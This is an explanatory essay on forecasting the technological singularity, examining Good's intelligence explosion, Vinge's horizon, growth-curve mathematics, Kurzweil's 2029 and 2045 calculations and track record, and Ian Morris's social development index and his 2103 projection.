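# Dating the technological singularity from long-range history

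## What a singularity date is meant to date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that nobody living before it can foresee human life afterwards. Writers disagree about what would cause it. Some believe that history has been speeding up for thousands or even billions of years, and they extend that acceleration forward to a particular year. Their estimates include 2026, 2029, 2045, 2047 and 2052. These dates refer to several different events that share the same name, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

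The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) brought the word into the subject in his obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. He recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept advancing faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, which gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops behaving normally, and "essential singularity" is a narrower technical term for an especially extreme kind. The physicist Sean Carroll (2024) gives the example of e raised to the power 1/x, which outgrows every power of 1/x as x shrinks to zero. Carroll adds that von Neumann never elaborated on the remark and may have been speaking casually.

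Von Neumann had a habit of forecasting from history. He knew the ancient world in great detail, and Ulam describes his political predictions as a kind of "analytic continuation", a mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam says most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it came true. Von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after the war, but it did not happen.

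### Four events under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature, many of which overlap. Four of them matter for the dated forecasts.

A singularity date can mark the arrival of machines that design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) expected people to build the first "ultraintelligent" machine and such machines to design all the later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person (quoted in Sandberg). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the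 last invention people ever needed to make. A date for this event marks the start of a feedback loop. The argument for the loop doesn't depend on whether history has accelerated, so Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or refute it.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, shifted attention to what people could know in advance. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become very close, or biology might improve the brain. Whichever came first, progress would then depend on minds that we cannot match, and our present models would be useless for predicting what they would do. Vinge noticed the effect first among his fellow science-fiction writers,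 who had once set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead and now found an "opaque wall" much closer to their own time.

Vinge also gave a window, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so his evidence covered a few decades rather than the whole of history. He knew that such forecasts had a poor record, and he cited both a colleague's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years and Good's opinion that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century. He added that if nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

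A third kind of date is the blow-up date, the year in which a curve fitted to a long record, such as world population, rises to infinity. Heinz von Foerster's 2026 is one example. Hardly anyone expects the measured quantity to become infinite. Panov, LePoire and colleagues work in big history, which studies the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, they place the blow-up date of evolution no more than a few decades away. Since nothing can evolve infinitely fast, they conclude that evolution must change how it proceeds before then.

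The last event is a merger of biological and silicon-based intelligence into one kind of mind or one larger being. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and treated it as one route to his horizon. He thought it probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Panov and colleagues describe human minds and AI forming a single "super-system" if machines cannot go on alone, or if they can but choose to stay. Ray Kurzweil's broader definition, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, is a period of change rapid and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. A merger could in principle come slowly, through one implant or interface after another, with no runaway and no single year in which it happened.

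Writers often combine these ideas, which can lead to contradictions. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the moderate versions of accelerating change, Vinge's horizon and Good's explosion support one another, while the strong versions conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This assumes that the new minds would not change the trend's speed, which contradicts Good, and that we can predict what they would do, which contradicts Vinge. On either Good's view or Vinge's, a curve drawn from the human past could at best date the arrival of such AI.

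### Three kinds of growth

Whether a record of the past can supply a date at all depends on the kind of growth in it. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, which means a constant doubling time:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here x₀ is the starting amount, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. A population of 100 million that doubles every 1,000 years reaches 200 million after 1,000 years, 400 million after 2,000 and about 100 billion after 10,000. It eventually passes any finite limit, but it is still finite in every year.

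In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. The simplest formula is

x(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant that sets the scale and T is the blow-up date. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and x rises without limit.

Suppose a population of 100 million doubles in 1,000 years, doubles again in 500, then in 250, then in 125, and so on. These doublings are complete after 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 1,875 years. Each one takes half of the time left before the 2,000-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. After t years, the population is 200 billion divided by (2,000 − t). It reaches 200 billion one year before the end and about 73 trillion one day before the end.

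No real population could follow the formula that far, but the formula may still describe the earlier centuries well. Sandberg compares it to the theory of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities. Physicists treat these as limits of the theory and still use it elsewhere. Carroll prefers the comparison with a phase transition, such as ice turning to water. The measured heat capacity of propane rises towards infinity at a certain temperature, but past that temperature the propane still exists, in a different state. If either comparison holds, the blow-up date is the latest that the old pattern of growth could end, and it may end long before. The formula does not show what would end it.

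Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that speeds up, passes an inflection point and levels off:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the pace of early growth, and m is the inflection point, when x reaches half of K. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow this curve. If the universe contains only so many useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, so knowledge would grow almost exponentially at first and then slow as it neared the ceiling. Physical resources also slow growth, even for a civilization that spreads into space, because the volume it can reach at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time.

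The hyperbola is the only one of these formulas that contains a date at which growth itself breaks down. That date, T, is easy to extract because the reciprocal, 1/x = (T − t)/C, is a straight line that falls to zero at T. In the example, 1/x drops to half its starting value in the first 1,000 years, so it reaches zero 2,000 years after the start. Two population counts are enough to find T, provided that the growth really is hyperbolic.

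An exponential curve has no singularity. Every stretch of it has the same shape at a different scale, so a forecaster who wants a year must choose a threshold and calculate when the curve will cross it. Vinge reports a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. Carroll gives a doubling time of about eighteen months for Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. At that pace, a factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings and brings parity with the brain in about 2007, while a factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings and brings it in about 2042. Both calculations use the same growth rate, so the 35-year gap comes entirely from the disagreement over how far computers were from matching the brain.

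The logistic formula contains a date, m, but early data provide almost no information about it. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years with a logistic curve that has the same starting value and early growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.94 |
| 40 | 16 | 15.8 |
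| 100 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | 970 |

For forty years the exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2 percent, well within the error of most historical statistics. The logistic curve passes its inflection point near year 100, and by year 150 the exponential is more than thirty times as high. Raising the ceiling to a million would delay the inflection point by about a century and barely change the early rows.

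Hyperbolic growth can be just as hard to recognize. Carroll warns that a limited stretch of noisy data may not show whether a quantity is growing exponentially or heading for infinity at a finite date. This is made harder because a small change in the law of growth can decide whether such a date exists. Sandberg lets the yearly increase in x be proportional to x raised to some power. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1, but x reaches infinity at a finite date if the power is even slightly higher. A power of 2 gives the simple hyperbola above. If the increase is instead x times (1 + log x), growth is faster than exponential but x stays finite for ever. Squaring the logarithm makes x infinite in finite time.

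### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

Forecasters usually present their evidence on graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a graph means different things depending on whether one axis or both are logarithmic.

On a log-linear plot, the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time in ordinary years. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A hyperbola bends upward and becomes vertical at the blow-up date, while a logistic curve starts out straight and then flattens. A straight line is therefore evidence of a constant doubling time, but it gives a date only if someone chooses a threshold.

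On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means that one quantity varies as a fixed power of the other. Hyperbolic growth can appear as a straight line on such a plot if the horizontal axis gives the years remaining until some end date. In the worked example, the population is 100, 200, 400 and 800 million when 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years remain. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the points lie on a straight line.

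To draw this plot, however, the author must first pick the end date. If we count back from the year 2100 instead of 2000, the remaining times become 2,100, 1,100, 600 and 350 years, and the same four populations no longer lie on a straight line. The change moves the oldest point by 5 percent and the latest by 40 percent, so which end date gives the straightest line depends mostly on the recent points. The end date never appears on the graph, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. If an author counts back from the present day, as is natural with ancient events, a perfectly straight line of this kind would put the blow-up date at the present.

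## Kurzweil's case for 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, has given the best-known dates in the subject. He expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, by which time people will have merged with their machines. He bases both dates mainly on the record of how much computation a dollar buys. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), his main statement of the case, Kurzweil says growth rates will stay finite, so 2045 is the year his curve crosses a chosen threshold rather than the year growth becomes infinite.

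### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil begins by arguing that nearly everyone underestimates future change. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people expect the next fifty years to bring as much change as the last fifty. His example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and the sceptics among them expected the rest to take a century. But if output doubles every year, completing the genome from that start takes about thirteen years, and the project did finish in 2003.

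He explains such growth by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in an information technology provides better tools for making the next one, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Investment adds a second feedback loop, because computing attracts more money as it gets cheaper, and that money speeds up its improvement. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to one that took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. This second loop should make the growth rate itself rise, which Kurzweil describes as exponential growth in the exponent, and he reported that the rate had risen. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he put the doubling time of computation per dollar at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it and less than one year by the time he spoke.

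The curve runs through several kinds of hardware. Moore's law covers only the fifth, integrated circuits, which Kurzweil told Edge came after electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors continued the trend. Kurzweil replies to those who expect a logistic curve that each kind of hardware levels off but a successor takes over. He expects the sixth kind to be three-dimensional circuits built from molecules. He accepts that physics sets a final limit on computation, but he puts it far beyond what the 2045 date requires.

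The latest version of the graph, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), runs from 1939 to 2023, and rough figures for older machines extend the trend back to the 1880s. The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The NZ Herald describes Kurzweil showing the line to a reporter and saying it was the reason humanity was only twenty years from the singularity.

Kurzweil doesn't need to foresee any particular invention to extend the line. He compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the whole obeys simple laws. The comparison makes his law of accelerating returns seem somewhat better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas the main evidence for Kurzweil's law is the set of curves it is supposed to explain.

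Kurzweil places the curve in a history of the universe with six epochs. In the first, atoms and molecules store information. In the second, life stores it in DNA. Brains appear in the third epoch and technology in the fourth. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, that intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers. Each epoch leads to the next, as when DNA produced brains, and brains, with the help of thumbs, produced technology. Progress also gets faster. The most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computers, by his count in 2005, were doubling in capacity every year.

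He supports this story with a plot showing shrinking gaps between cosmic and historical events, but he doesn't use the plot to calculate 2045. Data from the first computers onward are enough to get that date.

### From one brain to all of them

Kurzweil's calculation starts with the computing rate of a human brain, which he gets by scaling up estimates for small parts of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match the image processing done by a fiftieth of a gram of the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A model of how people locate sounds leads to about the same figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum leads to 10¹⁵. To be cautious, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ as the rate needed to do the same job as a brain. He allows up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's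 mind in detail.

From there the argument takes four steps, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces through the book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015):

1. Ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, have brains that together perform 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. By then the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of that size. Each year's new machines therefore perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.
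4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines perform 10³⁵. That is a billion times the total for all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the fourth step. He does not choose the early 2030s because machines that only equal humanity's brains would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why adding a second humanity's worth of computation every year would not be disruptive, or why the threshold should be a billionfold. The group also points out that Kurzweil counts the machines built in a year, when the natural comparison is with all the machines in use, though the difference is small if computers last only a few years.

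The date hardly depends on Kurzweil's guess about the brain. He calculated that if his estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, the singularity would come about eight years late, in 2053. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. Rapid exponential growth makes up for enormous errors in the starting figures, which is the most persuasive feature of the argument.

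An error in the growth rate affects the forecast much more. In the second and fourth steps, the computing that $1,000 buys grows from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second in about fourteen years. That requires thirty doublings, or one every five and a half months, which is more than twice the pace Kurzweil reported in 2005. The pace has since slowed. By Kurzweil's own count in 2024, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, or a doubling every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

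The table shows when each year's new machines would reach various multiples of the combined computing power of all human brains. It assumes that they match that power in 2031 and that spending stays at $1 trillion a year.

| New machines compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
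| 1,000 times | 2036 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 1 million times | 2040 | 2051 | 2058 |
| 1 billion times | 2045 | 2061 | 2071 |

At the pace Kurzweil now reports, the increase by 2045 would be roughly a thousandfold. That could still transform human life, but the billionfold increase he used to pick the year would arrive a generation later. Spending ten times as much would bring it forward by only four to five years.

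### The separate claim for 2029

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he has given since 1999. Judges in the test exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he calls human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity. Such AI would redesign itself faster and faster, until people without enhancements could no longer follow.

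This sounds like Good's intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between 2029 and 2045. He expects self-improving machines to keep his curve rising once the work becomes too fast for human engineers, the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky objected to. Someone who accepts 2029 could side with Good and think 2045 is far too late, or could doubt that a merger will ever happen.

Kurzweil derived the date from separate forecasts for hardware and software. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2010 and the same power to cost $1,000 by 2020. He knew that speed alone would not make a computer intelligent, and he expected the right program to come from reverse-engineering the brain, using scans and models to work out its methods. In 2005 he counted working models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred, and he believed that the resolution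 of brain scanners was doubling every year. On that basis he expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, leaving a few years to turn them into human-level AI. He later told Big Think that the reverse engineering itself would be complete by 2029.

Kurzweil's argument about software is much less rigorous than his argument about hardware, because he had no curve for understanding comparable to his price curve for computers. AI Impacts notes that he never measured software progress in years, so his argument does not guarantee that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

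### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this point in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They saw three ways to get the software, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of the three to produce human-level AI by 2045.

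Their best-known argument concerns the first route. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find, so understanding it gets harder as we learn more. They called this the "complexity brake". If they were right, understanding of the brain would grow more slowly than the data from scanners, which would double every year.

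Kurzweil replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had borrowed his book's title, apparently without reading the book, and had cited only a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The book does answer Allen, arguing that the brain's initial design can't be much more complex than the genome that specifies it. Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds between 30 million and 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, which he says is less than Microsoft Word. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. A scientist has to understand the pattern but can ignore most of the differences between copies.

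This limits how much there is to discover about the design, but it doesn't show how long the discovery will take, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to work out. Kurzweil also says that experience adds about a billion times as much information to a brain as the genome contains, and some of what Allen and Greaves found daunting may be in that added information.

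AI advanced before neuroscience had explained the brain. Developers trained large artificial neural networks, which imitate neurons only loosely, on huge collections of text and other data. This approach dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and Kurzweil credits its late success to cheap computing. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. Allen and Greaves may have been right that the brain is hard to understand, but their conclusion about AI now looks badly wrong. Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter enormously, though the software came from a different approach than the one he had emphasized.

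### What changed in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps both dates but describes 2045 differently. In 2005 Kurzweil compared the intelligence of a year's new machines with that of all humanity and put the ratio at a billion. In 2024 he compared an enhanced person with that person's own biological brain, and expected people to expand their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. He has also combined the two comparisons. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

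Kurzweil also cut his estimate of the brain's computing rate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴. With computing per dollar doubling every sixteen months, machines would match human brains about nine years sooner under the lower estimate, which offsets much of the delay from slower hardware growth.

Kurzweil expects simple brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it, to become part of daily life much as smartphones have. In the 2030s, as a step toward the merger, people would link the upper part of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud, in effect adding more layers to it. The machine part of a person's mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He gave the same decade in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), where he described devices the size of blood cells that would travel through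 the bloodstream into the brain and connect it to the cloud.

The computing in this plan is plausible on his own figures. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the current pace, so a link made in 2032 would reach the millions in 2045. The difficulty is the link itself, because the falling price of computation can't be used to predict when a safe connection to enormous numbers of neurons would be possible. Without that connection, cheaper computers would make AI more capable but would not change human brains.

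### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has reviewed 147 of his predictions and claims that 86 percent of them were accurate. An outside assessment, The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, finds more narrowly that many of his long-range forecasts about computing power came true almost exactly on time. He also predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion, which happened in 1997.

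A score of this kind depends heavily on how the scorer divides up the forecasts. In a short passage of *Accelerating Intelligence*, for instance, Kurzweil describes 2009. He expects fast wireless connections everywhere, which was right about the general direction. He also expects computers to disappear from view, eyeglasses and contact lenses to project images directly onto the retina, and websites to be virtual worlds that people enter. Someone who scores each statement separately will get a very different result from someone who judges whether the passage as a whole describes 2009.

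The table checks several of his more specific forecasts. It is too small a sample to give a percentage.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Roughly 10¹³ by 2023 |
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina | 2009 | Not in general use by 2009 |
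| A drug lets people eat as much as they want without gaining weight | About 2015 | No such drug by 2015 |

The figure of 10¹³ is a rough estimate that comes from multiplying the billion or so calculations per second that Kurzweil gave for a personal computer in 2005 by the 11,200-fold improvement he reports since then. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the 2020 forecast was off by a factor in the hundreds.

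Kurzweil's predictions about what computers can do have been more accurate than his predictions about what technology will do to the human body. This record supports his 2029 date much more than his 2045 date, which relies on devices inside the brain.

As of late 2026, the 2029 forecast looks close to right and may prove too cautious. The best AI models converse fluently on almost any subject, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As Kurzweil predicted, a machine would now have to hide some of its abilities to pass as human. Other forecasts have also moved towards his. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026.

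Two harder versions of the claim remain open. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules much stricter than the usual ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes him as saying that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". Today's models don't meet that standard. They are still uneven on long, open-ended projects, and robots are far behind people at many ordinary physical tasks.

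## Morris's index of social development and the years 2045 and 2103

Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing starts in the 1880s. Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, used a record that starts in 14,000 BCE and came to expect an equally drastic change this century. He originally wanted to know why a few nations around the North Atlantic came to dominate the world. He thought historians talked past one another because each school used its own evidence and definitions. In response, Morris's *Social Development* (2010) lays out a numerical index for comparing societies across the whole period.

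### How the index works

Social development, as Morris defines it, is a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual surroundings and get things done. He says the scores imply nothing about whether people are happier or morally better. His model was the United Nations Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. Morris looked for the smallest set of traits that would cover his own definition, and settled on four:

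- energy capture, meaning all the energy a person uses in a day as food, fuel and raw materials
- organization, for which he uses the population of the largest city
- war-making capacity
- information technology

For each trait, the society with the highest level in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society, past or present, scores in proportion. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so each point for energy represents 920 kilocalories. Tokyo had 26.7 million people, so each point for organization represents 106,800 city residents. The West scored 156.37 points for organization in 2000, based on New York's 16.7 million people, and 61.80 in 1900, based on London's 6.6 million. In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) weights all four traits equally because he had no reason to favour one over another, though he admits this may be wrong. The resulting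 maximum of 1,000 points applies only to the year 2000, and later societies can exceed it.

Morris scores East and West separately. He defines the West as the societies that descend from the first farmers of southwest Asia, and the East as those that descend from the first farmers of China. At each date he measures only the most developed part of each region, which he calls its core. The Western core lay mostly around Iraq, Egypt and the eastern Mediterranean until about 1400, then moved through western Europe and reached the United States. The Eastern core stayed in the valleys of the Yellow and Yangzi rivers for most of the record. It was Japan in 1900, and Japan together with eastern China in 2000.

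| Year | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| 1 CE | 43.30 | 34.20 |
| 1200 | 31.33 | 42.73 |
| 1700 | 40.98 | 45.29 |
| 1800 | 50.63 | 49.78 |
| 1900 | 170.24 | 71.09 |
| 2000 | 906.37 | 564.83 |

The Western score took about 9,000 years to double for the first time, then 2,750 years, then 2,150. The fourth doubling lasted until about 1830, because the score fell after the height of the Roman Empire and was still below its Roman level in 1700. Since 1830, each doubling has taken between forty and sixty years.

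Morris describes this as exponential growth with a rising exponent, and he sees the last two centuries as an extreme example of a process that has gone on for thousands of years. Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China who traces the West's lead to fairly recent causes, doubts this. In *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), he observes that the index has behaved completely differently since industrialization and wonders why Morris denies there was a break.

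The Western scores also grow too unevenly to give a single blow-up date. If they followed a hyperbola, any two of them would give the same year, but the scores for 1700 and 1800 give 2225, those for 1800 and 1900 give 1942, and those for 1900 and 2000 give 2023.

### Where 2103 and 2045 come from

In *Why the West Rules—For Now*, Morris (2010) assumes that East and West keep developing at their twentieth-century rates. The East has been growing faster, so it would catch the West in 2103, when both would score about 5,000 points on his index of social development. He calls this a "wonderfully ridiculous prediction".

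Morris takes the height of the curve more seriously than the year. A rise from 906 to 5,000 points would be more than four times as large as the rise since the Ice Age. He says it would bring cities of 140 million people and weapons that would make nuclear bombs as obsolete as machine guns made muskets. The size of the cities follows roughly from the scoring rules, since a quarter of 5,000 points corresponds to a city of about 134 million. If energy use also supplied a quarter of the points, each person would use about 1.15 million kilocalories a day, five times the American figure for 2000.

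The last chapter of Morris's book also mentions 2045, but he takes the year from Kurzweil, who derived it from the falling price of computation. Morris's index gives no reason to single out that year. If the Western score kept growing at its twentieth-century rate, it would reach roughly 1,920 in 2045, a little more than double its level in 2000. At the same rate, it would also have a little more than doubled between 1955 and 2000, when daily life changed a great deal but people remained recognizably human.

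The two dates are easy to confuse because Morris also uses 2103 in writing about a merger. In *The Next Giant Step for Humans*, an excerpt from the last chapter, Morris (2011) imagines historians looking back from 2103 on "the shift from carbon- to silicon-based intelligence". He thinks the shift might seem as inevitable to them as the move from foraging to farming seems to us. In this passage the merger has already happened by 2103, and Morris does not calculate when. He had adopted Kurzweil's idea of a merged being, which he compared to a body made of cells, but he later doubted that people would merge with machines at all.

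The index is therefore independent evidence for very rapid change, but not for Kurzweil's date. The two arguments also share some data, since a quarter of Morris's points for 2000 come from information technology, which includes the computers on Kurzweil's curve.

### Singularity or Nightfall

Morris expects the twenty-first century to be a race between two outcomes. One is something like Kurzweil's singularity, in which growth continues and transforms human biology. He calls the other Nightfall, a collapse of civilization worse than any before it. A review in the Australian magazine Quadrant connects the name with Isaac Asimov, whose 1941 story "Nightfall" describes a civilization that breaks down when darkness falls.

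His reason for taking collapse seriously is that growth has often produced the forces that ended it. Empires on the edges of the Central Asian steppe, for instance, turned it into a highway for trade and plunder, and migrations along it later helped to break up Rome and Han China. Morris finds the same five forces in all the great collapses:

- uncontrolled mass migration
- state failure
- famine
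- epidemic disease
- climate change

Morris notes that this could be a magazine's list of present-day dangers. Nuclear weapons make the danger greater, because the Romans and their invaders had no means of destroying everyone.

Morris also suggests that environmental disaster could contribute to the good outcome. He points out that sudden changes in the environment have favoured new kinds of brains before. About 1.8 million years ago, the drying of East Africa's forests seems to have helped larger-brained human ancestors replace *Homo habilis*. He suggests that this century's extinctions and shortages might likewise favour brains that combine human and machine. The analogy is speculative, because natural selection acted over many generations of animals that differed by chance, whereas engineers would have to design these brains, and a famine or a failed state would make their work harder.

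Many forecasters expect an outcome in between, with a future like the present but richer. Morris calls this the "*Star Trek* fallacy", after the television series whose characters have spaceships and teleportation but otherwise live much like people in 1960s Los Angeles. Technology on the scale he projects would change people as well as their tools. If growth stopped short of that, he would expect one or more of the five forces to be the cause, and a world with nuclear weapons might not survive them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that if humanity avoids abrupt extinction, its transformation is the only even vaguely plausible scenario.

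The case against a middle path is weaker than the case that growth can't continue unchanged. The index shows long periods in which neither outcome occurred. Morris finds a "hard ceiling" on farming societies at just over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, which Rome reached in the first century and Song China about a thousand years later. The Western score then fell by a third over six centuries. The Eastern score fell by only 15 percent between 1200 and 1400 and recovered most of the loss by 1600. These were terrible times for many people, but on the index they look like stagnation followed by recovery. Growth could also slow gradually for reasons unrelated to collapse, such as a shrinking population, and Morris himself expects world population to peak around 2050.

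Morris thinks humanity will probably avoid Nightfall. Unlike the Romans or the Song, people today know a good deal about how earlier societies failed, and he hopes historians will help them use that knowledge.

### How firm is 2103?

The projection to 2103 depends on only four scores in the record, those for the East and the West in 1900 and 2000. The scores for the preceding 15,900 years don't affect the date, though they show that development can accelerate and that the lead can pass between East and West.

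The table shows how the date changes under different assumptions. The calculations are new and not Morris's own, but they use his published scores.

| Assumption | Year the East catches the West |
|---|---|
| Each region gains as many points a year as in the twentieth century | Never |
| Each region keeps its twentieth-century percentage growth | 2118 |
| The same, with Western scores 10 percent lower and Eastern scores 10 percent higher | 2068 |
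| The same, with Western scores 10 percent higher and Eastern scores 10 percent lower | 2168 |
| Each of the four traits keeps its own percentage growth | 2036 |
| Only energy capture and city size count | 2015 |
| Only energy capture counts | Never |

If each region kept gaining points at its average yearly pace from the twentieth century, the East would never catch up, because the West gained 736 points over the century and the East 494. The East was ahead only in percentage growth, at about 2.1 percent a year against 1.7. If those rates continued, the East would overtake the West in 2118, fifteen years later than Morris's date. The difference is minor, since in 2103 the West would have about 5,070 points and the East about 4,780. Lowering the East's 1900 score by four points would move that date to 2103.

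The date is not very secure, because a change of four points moves it by fifteen years. The West led by 60 percent in 2000, and the East closes the gap at only 0.4 percent a year, so a small error in either figure changes the date a lot.

Morris concluded that errors of 10 percent in his scores would leave intact the overall pattern of which region led when, that 15 percent might change it, and that 20 percent would falsify his argument. He thinks errors of 20 percent are impossible because they would have absurd consequences. If Western scores were 20 percent too low and Eastern scores 20 percent too high, the Roman Empire at its height would have come within five points of industrial Japan in 1900. This is a sensible test of which region was ahead over thousands of years, but a forecast needs much greater precision. Even the 10 percent error that Morris considers harmless puts the crossing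 of the Eastern and Western scores anywhere between 2068 and 2168.

That range assumes the same error in the scores for 1900 and 2000. The 2000 scores are based on much better statistics, so it may be more realistic to put the whole error in the 1900 scores. The range then becomes 2079 to 2237, because changing only the earlier scores also changes the growth rates.

The choice of traits matters even more. War-making and information technology account for two thirds of the West's gain in the twentieth century. Without them, its score grows by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5.3, and the East, helped by Tokyo's enormous growth, would have caught up in about 2015. Morris also considered an index based only on energy and found that it gives much the same picture of the past, with the West ahead for 90 percent of the time since the Ice Age. But on that index the East would never catch up, since Western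 energy use grew faster in percentage terms as well.

The row for separate traits shows a further problem with projecting a combined score. In the West during the twentieth century, war-making capacity grew fiftyfold and information technology nearly eightyfold, while energy use grew only two and a half times. If each trait continued at its own pace, the two fast ones would soon dominate the score, and the West would have about 33,000 points in 2100. Morris's figure of 5,000 is therefore possible only if war-making and information technology grow far more slowly than they did in the twentieth century, or if all four rates somehow adjust to keep the total on course.

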